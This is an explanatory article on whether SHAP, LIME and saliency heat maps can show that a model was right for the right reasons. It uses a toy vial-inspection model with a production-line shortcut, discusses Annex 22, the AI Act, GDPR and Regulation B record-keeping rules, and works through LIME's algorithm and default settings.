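# SHAP, LIME and heat maps for single predictions, and whether they show that a model was right for the right reasons

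## What an explanation of one prediction claims

SHAP, LIME and saliency heat maps explain a single output of a machine-learning model by scoring each input for the part it played in that output. SHAP stands for "Shapley Additive Explanations" and LIME for "Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations". A saliency heat map shows the scores as colours laid over a picture. People use these methods because a trained model consists of thousands to billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from these numbers why the model classified a scan as cancer or rejected a loan application.

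The scores are also easy to file, which is useful for anyone who has to keep records. *Annex 22* is a draft European rulebook for medicine factories from PIC/S, a cooperation scheme of medicines inspectorates. It mentions all three methods and calls for a review of the features behind a model's decisions to ensure that they are appropriate. Such a review makes sense only under the strong assumption that the scores can show that a model was right for the right reasons.

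A *model* is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training program sets by fitting the function to examples. A *feature* is one input to the model, or one part of an input: an applicant's income, a word in a letter, a patch of an image. A *prediction* is the model's output for one input, even if it isn't about the future, as with "reject this item". An *attribution* is a set of scores, one for each feature's part in one prediction, and a *heat map* is an attribution for an image. The PIC/S glossary uses "feature" more loosely, for a pattern that a model learns from data. A model may have learned to respond to the glint of a glass splinter, which is a feature in the PIC/S sense, but a heat map can mark only the patch of the image where the glint lies.

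### A model that rejects vials

Suppose a plant fills glass vials with an injectable medicine on two lines, A and B. A camera photographs each vial, and a model computes a reject score from two features, whether the picture shows a particle and whether the vial came from line B:

score = 0.10 + 0.30 (if there is a particle) + 0.20 (if the vial came from line B) + 0.30 (if both hold)

The plant rejects any vial that scores above 0.50. Only four kinds of vial are possible.

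| Vial | Score | What happens | What should happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, line A | 0.10 | accept | accept |
| Clean, line B | 0.30 | accept | accept |
| Particle, line A | 0.40 | accept | reject |
| Particle, line B | 0.90 | reject | reject |

The particle is a good reason to reject the vial, since foreign matter in an injection can harm a patient. The production line is a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the data at hand but is not a good reason for the decision. Perhaps a worn part on line B shed most of the particles in the training data. Line B may then have produced more bad vials, but that is not a reason to reject this vial, and the pattern will no longer hold once someone replaces the part.

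Ordinary testing can easily miss this problem. If 98 of the 100 contaminated vials in a test set came from line B, the model catches 98% of them by flagging every vial from that line.

### One prediction or the whole model

The formula above is a *global* explanation because it covers every vial the plant will ever fill. "The particle added 0.60 to the score of this vial" is a *local* explanation, about a single prediction. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines both terms precisely. A local explanation is a simple model that closely approximates the original for all inputs within some distance *r* of the input in question. A global explanation has to do the same over the whole region where people intend to use the original model. The local definition doesn't require the simple model to match the original beyond distance *r*.

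Some models, such as linear models and decision trees, are readable by design (*Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, 2026). The vial formula is also readable by design, because the formula is both the model and its explanation. A real inspection model would more likely be a neural network working on raw pixels, so an engineer would need a *post-hoc* explanation, which a separate method computes after training. Some post-hoc methods work only on certain classes of model, such as neural networks, while others, such as LIME, work on any model (*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, 2025).

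According to the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), building the explanation into the model can reduce its accuracy, while a post-hoc explanation may not follow the true rationale of the prediction. A post-hoc explanation is a separate description of the model, and that description can be wrong. A model that anyone can read can still rely on a shortcut, as the vial formula does.

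### Two senses of "reason"

"Why did the model reject this vial?" can be a question about what caused the output or about what justifies rejecting the vial. Philosophers have long made the same distinction for human action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a reason in its favour. A corrupt minister may introduce it because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks, which is a bad reason but doesn't make the tax any worse.

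The parallel is loose, because a model has no motives. The reasons an attribution gives are closer to a further category in the encyclopedia, reasons that explain an action without favouring it or having motivated anybody. An attribution can show that the line raised the score, but no computation on the model can show whether it *ought* to, because that is a question about medicines and machinery.

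The literature on AI blurs the two senses fairly often. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) notes that the field has not agreed on definitions of "explanation" and "justification". *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper, found that regulators have no commonly agreed definition of explainability either, and compared several official ones. US agencies define it as "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs". Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority describes it as the degree to which people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. Both definitions concern causes, so a clear statement that the model rejected a vial because it came from line B would fully satisfy either one.

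*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) separates epistemic justification, which concerns how reliable the output is, from moral justification, which concerns matters such as fairness and legitimacy. For vials, almost only the epistemic kind matters. In lending, the moral kind matters too, because a postcode might predict default quite well and a bank still shouldn't use it. "Proper ground" has to cover both kinds, and somebody who knows the field has to decide what qualifies.

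### A horse and a phrase

The standard example of right answers for the wrong reasons is Clever Hans, a stallion who tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof. Wilhelm von Osten, a retired Berlin schoolteacher, exhibited him in the early 1900s. A commission looked for trickery in 1904 and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then ran the experiments that explained the performance.

In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst reports that the horse answered 90 to 100% of questions correctly when the questioner knew the answer, but at most 10% when the questioner did not. Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 tests where he could see the questioner, but in only two of the 35 where he certainly could not. The cue was the questioner's posture. After setting a problem, the questioner bent forward very slightly, and Hans began to tap. At the right number,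 the questioner's head jerked up by a barely visible amount, and Hans stopped. When Pfungst asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but stayed bent until the count reached 14, Hans tapped 14 times.

Onlookers had seemingly good evidence that the horse, Clever Hans, could do arithmetic. When the upward jerk of the questioner's head came a little late, the horse pulled back a hoof already on its way down, which looked just like a pupil catching his own mistake. More correct answers or closer study of the hoof would not have settled whether he was calculating. Pfungst settled it by changing what the horse could see while keeping the problem the same. Similarly, we can say that a model *relies* on a feature if its output changes when the feature changes and the rest stays fixed. Machine-learning researchers now speak of a "Clever Hans" model when correct outputs come from a shortcut.

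"Right for the right reasons" became a term of the field through Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), whose paper *Right for the Right Reasons* is about training models to avoid features that experts have marked as irrelevant. They call a model accurate if most of its predictions are correct, and right for the right reasons only if its learned rules also hold up on new data and agree with what experts in the field know. One of their experiments shows the difference using pictures of handwritten digits, each with a small grey square in a corner. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. Their network scored 99.6% in training and 55% in the test, compared with 98% and 96% on the same digits without the squares.

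That definition concerns a model's rules across all the inputs it may receive, whereas an attribution concerns one prediction. The difficulty starts when we apply the phrase "right for the right reasons" to a single case.

### The four claims

Anyone who holds up an attribution and concludes that *this* output was right for the right reasons is making four claims at once:

1. The attribution is faithful, meaning that it describes what the model in fact computes.
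2. The features with high scores are proper grounds for the decision.
3. The output is correct.
4. The output is correct because of those features, so it would stay correct where the shortcut fails.

The vial model is simple enough to pull them apart.

**A faithful attribution can reveal bad grounds.** A vial from line B with a particle in it scores 0.90, and a clean vial from line A scores 0.10, so the attribution has to account for a difference of 0.80. Removing the particle from the first vial lowers its score by 0.60, and changing its line to A instead lowers it by 0.50. These drops add up to more than 0.80 because the last term of the formula needs both features, so either change removes it. Every method needs a rule for dividing that term between the features, but any sensible rule gives the line a substantial share. In this favorable case, a reviewer sees the line in the record and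 asks why it affects the score.

An unfaithful attribution could put the whole 0.80 on the particle, and the reviewer would still sign. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. An explanation can have either one without the other. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats checking faithfulness as an open problem, because researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly and have to use proxies, whose results vary with the task and the model.

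*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested heat maps on models trained to tell cats from dogs. One group of models was trained with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, which made the watermark a usable shortcut. A second group was trained with the watermark on half of each, and a third with no watermark. Heat maps from five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in all three groups. The watermark did affect the third group, which performed slightly worse when it was present. But a reviewer who took the highlighting as a sign of a learned shortcut would have been wrong about two of the three groups.

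**A model can rely on good evidence and still be wrong.** Suppose a vial from line A contains a particle and scores 0.40. Compared with a clean vial from line A, the particle contributed 0.30 and the line contributed nothing. The attribution is faithful, and the particle is what an inspector should care about, but the score is too low for the vial to be rejected, so it goes out to a hospital. The attribution shows how the model arrived at 0.40 but doesn't show whether that score was high enough.

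**A correct output can depend on the shortcut even when the attribution is faithful and the line's score is zero.** Suppose we now compare the line B vial that contains a particle with a clean vial from the same line, which scores 0.30. The score rises by 0.60, and the attribution assigns all of it to the particle and zero to the line, because the line did not change. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed research on explanation in philosophy and psychology and concluded that people ask why one thing happened rather than another. The attribution correctly explains why the score is 0.90 rather than 0.30. The comparison vial is called the *baseline*, and the choice of baseline determines which difference the attribution explains.

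So the attribution is faithful, it points to a good reason for rejecting the vial, and the rejection is correct. But an identical vial from line A, with an identical particle, would score 0.40 and pass.

A second model, 0.30 + 0.60 (if there is a particle), ignores the line. It gives the vial from line B the same score of 0.90 and, with the same baseline, the same attribution. On line A it would give 0.90 again and catch the particle. The two models' records for the vial from line B are identical, but only the second model is safe. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that after seeing a prediction, a user can still imagine many functions that would have produced it, and that an explanation is informative only if it rules out at least one of them. The vial's attribution rules out some, such as a model that scores on the line alone, but it doesn't rule out the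 unsafe model.

Clark and colleagues measured the cat and dog models' performance as the chance that a model ranks a random picture of one animal correctly against a random picture of the other, where guessing gives 0.5. Models trained with the watermark as a shortcut scored 0.92 while the shortcut held, but 0.79 when the watermark appeared equally often on cats and dogs. For the vial, running the model again with the same particle but a different line would expose the same weakness, as Pfungst's test with the blinders did.

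## What regulators ask to have recorded, and why

Annex 22 is unusual in naming methods of explanation. Binding laws in Europe and the United States require logs, outputs that users can interpret, or reasons for a refusal, but they let whoever runs the model choose the method. The rules also have different purposes, so a record that works well for one can be useless for another.

### The draft rules for medicine factories

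Annex 22 would become part of the EU's rules on good manufacturing practice, which govern how factories make and check medicines. According to the European Commission, a working group of inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) drafted it in cooperation with PIC/S.

The PIC/S draft covers models that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Such a model must be static, meaning that it doesn't keep learning in use, and deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. Generative AI, including large language models, "should not be used" for these critical tasks. A plant may use it in less critical work if qualified staff take responsibility for checking the outputs. The draft would clearly cover a vial-inspection network whose weights are frozen after training.

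Under clause 8.1, the system should record which features in the test data contributed to a particular decision, such as a rejection, and the plant should use SHAP, LIME or heat maps "where applicable". Clause 8.2 makes a review of those features part of approving the test results, to ensure that the model bases its decisions on "relevant and appropriate features". Clause 9.1 adds the model's confidence score for each test prediction to the record, where applicable. Under clause 7.4, the plant keeps all of the test documentation, the test data and, where relevant, the physical test objects. The vial plant might therefore keep each test vial along with its picture, confidence score and heat map.

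Clause 8.1 applies only "during testing". The clauses on daily operation cover changes to the model, performance monitoring, drift in the input data and records of human review, but none requires an attribution. The plant therefore does not need to keep an explanation on file for a vial that the model rejects two years after approval. If it wants to be able to explain that rejection later, it has to keep the picture, the exact model and the settings of the explanation method on its own initiative.

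The draft makes a process expert responsible for the acceptance criteria, but it doesn't specify who reviews the features under Clause 8.2, how many predictions they should look at, or what happens if they find a bad one. The reviewer also looks at explanations of single predictions but then approves a whole model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues regard local explanations as mainly a concern of individual customers, and global ones as mainly a concern of developers, validators and regulators. A reviewer can read many local explanations, but someone still has to judge whether 500 heat maps that highlight the particle represent the next million vials.

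A different part of the draft would work better for the vial model. Under clause 3.2, the plant must divide the possible inputs into subgroups, for instance by site or equipment, and section 5 requires enough test data from every subgroup to measure performance. A plant that treated lines A and B as subgroups would need far more than two contaminated vials from line A. The model would score each of them at 0.40 and miss them all, so the test would reveal a problem without any attribution.

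But someone has to think of the production line as a subgroup beforehand. A heat map can draw attention to a feature nobody had thought of, such as a scratch on the camera lens, and this is probably the best argument for clause 8.1.

Confidence scores help with a different error. Clause 9.2 suggests flagging very uncertain cases as "undecided". If the plant treats scores near 0.50 as low confidence, the contaminated vial from line A, at 0.40, might go to a human inspector. The contaminated vial from line B would not be flagged, because it scores 0.90, partly as a result of the shortcut.

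The draft has two sections on test data but none on training data, where the vial model picked up its shortcut. Many people who commented on the draft asked for a section on training data and bias. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' working group, discussed these requests in the Cell & Gene interview *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026). He said that manufacturers want to know how to demonstrate that training data are representative and how to manage bias and gaps, and that the drafting group was still considering its approach.

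### A draft under revision

The public consultation ran from July to October 2025. In February 2026, EMA (2026) reported about 1,300 comments and expected to publish the final document by the end of the year. The expected date later moved to early 2027, according to EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) from a meeting on 16 June. The annex was still a draft on 4 November, as the compliance adviser Sachin Bhandari noted in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*.

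Most of the public argument has been about generative AI. Industry associations want the option of using it in critical applications, and the consultation suggested some support for that. EMA held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to collect expert evidence. The first day was open, and the second was closed for the drafting group. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists speakers from industry and professional associations as leading all six topics. Cuddy said the drafting group would decide whether the annex's rules should depend on a model's impact on patients and products instead of on whether the model is deterministic.

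EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* lists the workshop questions, which concern guardrails, validation, human oversight and security. None mentions explainability or feature attribution. So there is no public sign that clauses 8.1 and 8.2 are about to be removed, although any of the 1,300 comments may have led to changes in their wording.

Allowing generative models would make clause 8.1 much harder to apply. As Pérez-Cruz and colleagues explain, a language model picks each word partly at random, so the same input can produce different outputs. An engineer who reruns such a model to explain an answer may get a different answer.

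### Logs and oversight in the AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on AI. Its most demanding requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and hiring, and certain products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Annex III does not list vial inspection. The Act calls the organisation that develops a system the "provider" and the one that uses it the "deployer".

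Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime (the official text is in the European Commission's *Article 12*). Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* sets out the logs' three purposes: to identify risks and substantial modifications, to help the provider monitor the system after sale, and to help the deployer monitor it in operation. Article 26 requires deployers to keep any logs they control for at least six months.

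Such logs don't usually include attributions. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* lists their usual contents as inputs, outputs, timestamps, model versions, errors and calls to other software. The paper argues that even this is too little for work that people and AI systems share, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight rather than from one bad output. For explaining a prediction later, though, the input and the model version are the most useful entries, because an engineer can use them to compute an attribution afterwards and needs them to check an existing one.

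Articles 13 and 14 deal more directly with explanation. Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to override its output, stay aware of the human tendency to rely too much on a machine, and interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available. The Act sets no standard for how faithful those tools have to be.

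The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people the right to ask for an explanation of a deployer's decision if it rests on the output of an Annex III system, has legal or similarly significant effects on them, and in their view harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. The explanation must be "clear and meaningful" and cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. If a bank combines a model's score with a loan officer's judgement and its own lending limits, a list of SHAP values would cover only the score.

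The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. A contribution from AlgoSoc predicts a more limited effect, since the right covers only high-risk systems and is overshadowed by an older right in EU privacy law. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

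*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the dates in July 2026. Under the amended *Article 113*, the duties in Articles 12, 13, 14 and 26 start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The postponement doesn't mention the chapter containing Article 86, so on a literal reading that article has applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. However, the article that defines high-risk systems is postponed, so it's unclear how much anyone can use the right in Article 86 before December 2027.

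### Reasons for a person who was refused

The older right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22. In that case, an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

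The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would suffice, because an explanation has to be concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A firm that invokes trade secrets has to show the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the firm's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

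The court's suggestion describes a counterfactual explanation, which identifies a change that would have altered the outcome. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues give the example of a mortgage that the bank would have approved if the applicant's average debt had been 15% lower. A SHAP score for debt measures how much the debt contributed to the prediction, so it doesn't show how much lower the debt would have had to be for approval.

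Counterfactuals can also expose a shortcut that an attribution misses. For the contaminated vial from line B, the attribution gave the line zero because the baseline was a clean vial from the same line. The counterfactual "The same vial from line A would have passed" shows that the prediction depended on the line, but someone has to choose to vary the line to find it. "Without the particle, the vial would have passed" is equally true and sounds reassuring, but it doesn't reveal the shortcut.

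In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles a refused loan applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. A lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary to the regulation requires the actual reasons, even where their connection with creditworthiness may not be clear to the applicant. Its example is the age of a car, which the lender must report without having to explain why an old car counts against an applicant. The lender's duty here is to report what caused the refusal, and whether it may use a given factor is a separate legal question.

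The commentary also shows that the baseline problem is old. When a lender picks reasons from a points-based credit score, it may choose the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of either people who only just passed or all applicants.

| | Income | Credit history |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 20 | 30 |
| Average of those who just passed | 25 | 45 |
| Average of all applicants | 40 | 40 |

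Compared with applicants who just passed, the applicant is 5 points short on income and 15 short on credit history, so credit history is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, the gaps are 20 points on income and 10 on credit history, so income is the main reason. Both answers follow from the same scorecard, and the commentary allows either.

A lender that uses a neural network also has difficulty finding out what each factor contributed. In Circular 2022-03, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation B, warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, and that this may be impossible for less interpretable models. The bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. But the regulation remains in force, and a lender whose software names the wrong factor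 has not given the actual reason, as the regulation requires.

### Guidance for banks and insurers

Financial supervisors also issue guidance on "model risk", the danger of losses or bad decisions from faulty models. It deals mainly with models as a whole, covering who approves and monitors them and how the bank documents and validates them. The latest US guidance for banks is the Federal Reserve's letter SR 26-2 of April 2026. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that under the earlier guidance, from 2011, business units should be able to question a model's assumptions when its outputs don't seem to make sense. That is difficult if nobody can tell what the model responded to.

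Insurance supervisors have gone further and named methods. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, a July 2025 paper from the supervisors' international association suggests that insurers might deploy complex systems only together with tools such as LIME or Shapley values, on which SHAP is based. The paper recognises that these tools have limitations and suggests that insurers could choose a simpler model where the risk is high or the tools are weak.

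The association's sample explanation for a customer attributes a premium 40% to driving history, 30% to vehicle type and 20% to location. This is easy to read, but it leaves out the baseline, so a driver can't tell whether driving history accounts for 40% of the difference from an average customer's premium or from the lowest premium.

| Instrument | Status, December 2026 | What someone stores or tells | Stage | Method named |
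|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annex 22, clauses 8.1 and 8.2 | Draft, final text planned for early 2027 | Features behind decisions on test data, with a review | Testing | SHAP, LIME, heat maps |
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 26 | Adopted, duties start 2027 or 2028 | Event logs, for at least six months | Operation | None |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Adopted, duties start 2027 or 2028 | Information for interpreting and overseeing outputs | Design and operation | None |
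| AI Act, Article 86 | Applies since August 2026 on a literal reading | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | After a decision, on request | None |
| GDPR, as read in C-203/22 | In force | Procedure and principles actually applied | On request | None, though counterfactuals may suffice |
| Regulation B | In force | Specific principal reasons | After a refusal | None required, two accepted for credit scores |
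| Insurance supervisors' paper | Guidance | Influence of each variable on the output | Deployment | Shapley values, LIME |

### What the records are for

The most modest purpose of these records is to trace a fault. If a plant finds glass in vials that the model had accepted, engineers need to know which version of the model ran and what image the camera took, and logs can provide both. An attribution may speed up the search. An unfaithful one will waste some time, but the engineers can test their suspicions on the model itself.

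A person who contests a decision is in a weaker position, because they usually have no access to the model and so cannot check whether the explanation is faithful to it. If a lender cites an applicant's income when their postcode in fact drove the model's output, the applicant may spend a year increasing their income and get refused again. They may also never learn that they had grounds for a complaint.

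Records also make it possible to hold someone accountable. According to Bhandari, Annex 22 lets a plant test a model less if a person makes decisions with the model's help, but that person then becomes a documented and monitored part of the process. Under clause 10.5, the plant keeps records of this person's work, which may include checking every output. These records can show that a named person looked at an output and approved it, but it takes experiments to show whether people who look at explanations notice shortcuts.

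Only the review in clause 8.2 is explicitly meant to catch predictions made for bad reasons before a model goes into use. This is also the most demanding purpose, because the reviewer has mostly correct outputs and must find out whether some were correct for a bad reason. An engineer tracing a fault already knows about the failure, and a refused applicant already knows about the refusal. For the review to work, the attributions must be faithful, the reviewer must recognise an improper feature, and the sample must include cases where that feature appears.

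### Using models that nobody can fully explain

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list five limitations of explanation techniques. An explanation may not represent the model's actual decision. Small changes in the input can produce a drastically different explanation. An explanation may fail to hold for a wider population. There is no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete. A misleading explanation can also look plausible.

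The last two seem especially serious together for a regulator. Without an accepted test of correctness, an inspector has little to go on except whether an explanation makes sense, which favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. The paper suggests that regulators may need to require several methods for complex models, since any one of them may not be fully informative. Disagreement between methods would at least be a warning, although they can also agree and all be wrong.

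The current guidelines demand closer scrutiny of riskier models, and they count a lack of explainability as one source of risk. The paper points out the irony that they therefore demand the most explanation from the models that are hardest to explain. A strict reading would rule out many neural networks, and banks and insurers would lose whatever these models do better.

One proposal would let firms use some models that fall short of the explainability standard. A model would have to perform "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones, its shortfall in explainability would have to be limited, and the regulator would consider how risky the use is. In return, the firm would accept safeguards such as frequent stability tests, continuous monitoring of outputs, stronger data governance and human oversight. Automatic circuit breakers could halt the model in extreme situations. If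 a bank used such a model to calculate the capital it must hold, regulators could restrict the model to certain kinds of exposure or set a stricter minimum for the result.

This proposal is reasonable if explanations are as unreliable as the paper's own list implies. It replaces a document of doubtful accuracy with tests and limits that a supervisor can verify. The paper mentions one objection, that complex models don't always predict better than interpretable ones. A more serious objection is that the better performance can itself come from a shortcut. The vial model detects contaminated vials only if they come from line B, but if nearly all the contaminated vials in the test set do, it might well outperform a model that doesn't use the shortcut.

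The paper partly answers this in a passage about making developers justify complex models. Developers could compare the complex model with simpler challenger models across various scenarios with substantially different inputs. If one of those scenarios moved the contaminated vials to line A, the complex model would lose its advantage.

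## How LIME explains a prediction

LIME makes thousands of altered copies of an input, runs the model on each one, and fits a simple formula to the outputs. The formula's coefficients are the scores that LIME reports. The method needs only the model's outputs, not access to its inner workings. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?*, and Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, counted 21,343 papers that cited it by January 2025.

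### The algorithm

1. Divide the input into parts that can be present or absent. In a text, the parts are words. In an image, they are segments of similar colour, also called superpixels. In a table, LIME sorts each number into a bin, so a part might be "income between 30,000 and 45,000".
2. Switch parts off at random to make a sample. A word disappears, a segment turns into a flat patch of colour, and an income moves to another bin.
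3. Run the model on every sample.
4. Give each sample a weight that is larger the closer the sample is to the original input.
5. Fit a linear formula with few terms to the model's outputs, so that errors on heavily weighted samples count most.
6. Report the coefficients as scores.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the task as a minimisation:

explanation of x = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

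L(f, g, π) = sum over all samples z of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here f is the model, and g is a candidate from G, a class of simple formulas. The model takes the sample z as input, while the formula takes z′, a list of ones and zeros marking which parts are on or off. The loss L is large if the formula fits the model badly near x. The *proximity kernel* π turns the distance D into a weight, and the *kernel width* σ sets how quickly the weight falls as D grows. The penalty Ω keeps the formula short. For text and images, Ω is infinite for any formula with more than K non-zero coefficients.

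The documentation of the LIME package gives these defaults:

| | Tables | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Parts | Quarters of the data for each number | Words | Segments |
| Distance | Euclidean | Cosine | Cosine |
| Kernel width | 0.75 × √(number of columns) | 25 | 0.25 |
| Scores shown | 10 | 10 | 5 segments |

Other packages have other defaults. The R version from tidymodels, for instance, uses a different distance, called Gower distance.

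Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME's faithfulness on models whose important features they knew. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words to classify any review of a book or DVD. On average, LIME's explanations recovered more than 90% of those words. This is good evidence of faithfulness, but the conditions suited LIME. The models were simple, and their only input was which words occur in a review, so a review with a few words missing was still a plausible input.

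### Two meanings of "near"

The vial from line B that contains a particle scores 0.90. Switching the particle off gives a clean vial, and switching the line off gives a vial from line A. Two parts have only four combinations, so we can fit the formula exactly, without sampling or a penalty.

| Particle | Line B | Model's score | Weights favouring nearby vials | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
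| on | on | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| on | off | 0.40 | 0.5 | 1 |
| off | on | 0.30 | 0.5 | 1 |
| off | off | 0.10 | 0.1 | 1 |

The first set of weights gives a score of 0.54 for the particle and 0.44 for the line. Equal weights give 0.45 and 0.35 for the same model, because they define "near" differently.

The difference comes only from the vial model's joint term, the 0.30 for both features together, which a linear formula lacks. Under either set of weights, the particle gets the 0.30 it adds alone and the line gets the 0.20 it adds alone. Each feature also gets part of the joint term, 0.24 under the first set of weights and 0.15 under the second. As the weight of the vial with both features off approaches zero, this part approaches the full 0.30, and the scores approach 0.60 and 0.50, the drops we get by removing one feature at a time.

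We can't use the quality of the fit to choose between the two answers, because both fits look excellent. The first formula explains 97% of the weighted variation in the model's scores, and the second explains 94%. LIME's scores also don't have to add up to any particular total. The first pair adds up to 0.98, although the vial's score is only 0.80 higher than that of a clean vial from line A.

Both answers still help a reviewer looking for shortcuts, because both give the line a large score. For the safe model from the first section, 0.30 + 0.60 (if there is a particle), LIME would give the particle 0.60 and the line zero under any weights. So LIME can distinguish two models that looked identical when the baseline was a clean vial from line B.

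LIME can measure the production line's effect only if some of its samples have a different line from the vial being explained. For categories such as the line, the software draws new values in proportion to their frequency in the training data. If 1% of the training vials came from line A, only about 50 of the 5,000 samples would. If none did, LIME could not measure the line's effect.

### How local the default settings are

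*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the choice of neighbourhood as one of the hidden assumptions behind attribution methods. In LIME's software, the default neighbourhood for tables is surprisingly large. The kernel divides by 2σ² instead of σ², so a sample in which every feature has moved to a different bin gets a weight of exp(−1/1.125), or about 0.41, however many columns the table has. That is about 41% of the weight given to a sample in which every feature stays in its original bin.

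A large kernel width can remove nearly all of LIME's locality. DIANNA's *lime_image*, a wrapper around the original LIME software, sets the default kernel width for images to 25, while the original uses 0.25. A picture with half of its segments switched off gets a weight of about 0.50 at a width of 0.25 but more than 0.999 at 25, where all samples count almost equally.

A narrower kernel isn't always better. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) proved in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that the scores shrink to zero as the width does. They also found that a score can change sign at intermediate widths, as it did for one feature of a model trained on wine data. They therefore recommend large widths and consider the default satisfactory. Large widths avoid the erratic scores, but the explanation then describes the model's average behaviour over much of the table more than its behaviour near one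 applicant.

### What the scores converge to

Because the samples are random, two runs of LIME give somewhat different scores, but the scores settle down as the number of samples grows. Garreau and von Luxburg derived the values they settle at. For a wide kernel and p bins per feature, the score of a feature approaches

p/(p − 1) × (average output with the feature in its original bin − average output over all samples)

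The factor is 2 when there are two equally likely values. The vial model's average score is 0.65 with a particle and 0.425 overall. Twice the difference is 0.45, as in the example with equal weights. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) found the same formula for images, also with a factor of 2, in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*

Some of the theory is reassuring. LIME gives a feature that the model ignores a score of zero, apart from sampling noise. If a model is the sum of two others, its explanation is the sum of theirs. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) showed that this also holds approximately for text. For a linear model, each score is proportional to the model's coefficient.

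However, the factor of proportionality differs between features and can be zero. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) ran a slightly simplified LIME on the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, in which both features matter equally. With a kernel width of 1, the scores were about 11.4 and −4.1. With a width of 0.53, the second score fell to zero.

The default version doesn't have this problem with linear models, but changing the number of bins can have the same effect. A feature's score depends on how far the average value in its bin is from the average of the other bins. If the feature's value falls in the middle bin of five evenly spaced ones, that distance is zero, so the score is zero however strongly the model relies on the feature. When Garreau and von Luxburg switched from four bins to five, the scores of all ten features of a linear model fell nearly to zero. A LIME score of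 zero is therefore weak evidence that the model ignored a feature.

Binning also means that two inputs whose features all fall into the same bins get the same explanation, up to sampling noise. If a bank's model approves an applicant who earns 44,000 and rejects one who earns 31,000, and both incomes fall into the same bin, LIME may produce identical scores for both decisions.

### Samples unlike any real input

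Most image networks need a value for every pixel, so a segment of an image usually has to be replaced rather than deleted like a word from a sentence. Ribeiro and colleagues greyed out the segments they switched off, while the current software by default fills each one with its average colour. Both methods remove the texture and edges inside the segment, such as the glint of a glass splinter, and leave a flat patch with a sharp outline, which the network may never have seen in training.

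The LIME software paints over each segment of the image with a probability of one half. With 100 segments, which is typical, the average sample has 50 painted over, and probably none of the 1,000 samples has fewer than 30. A "local" explanation of an image therefore depends mostly on pictures that are about half covered.

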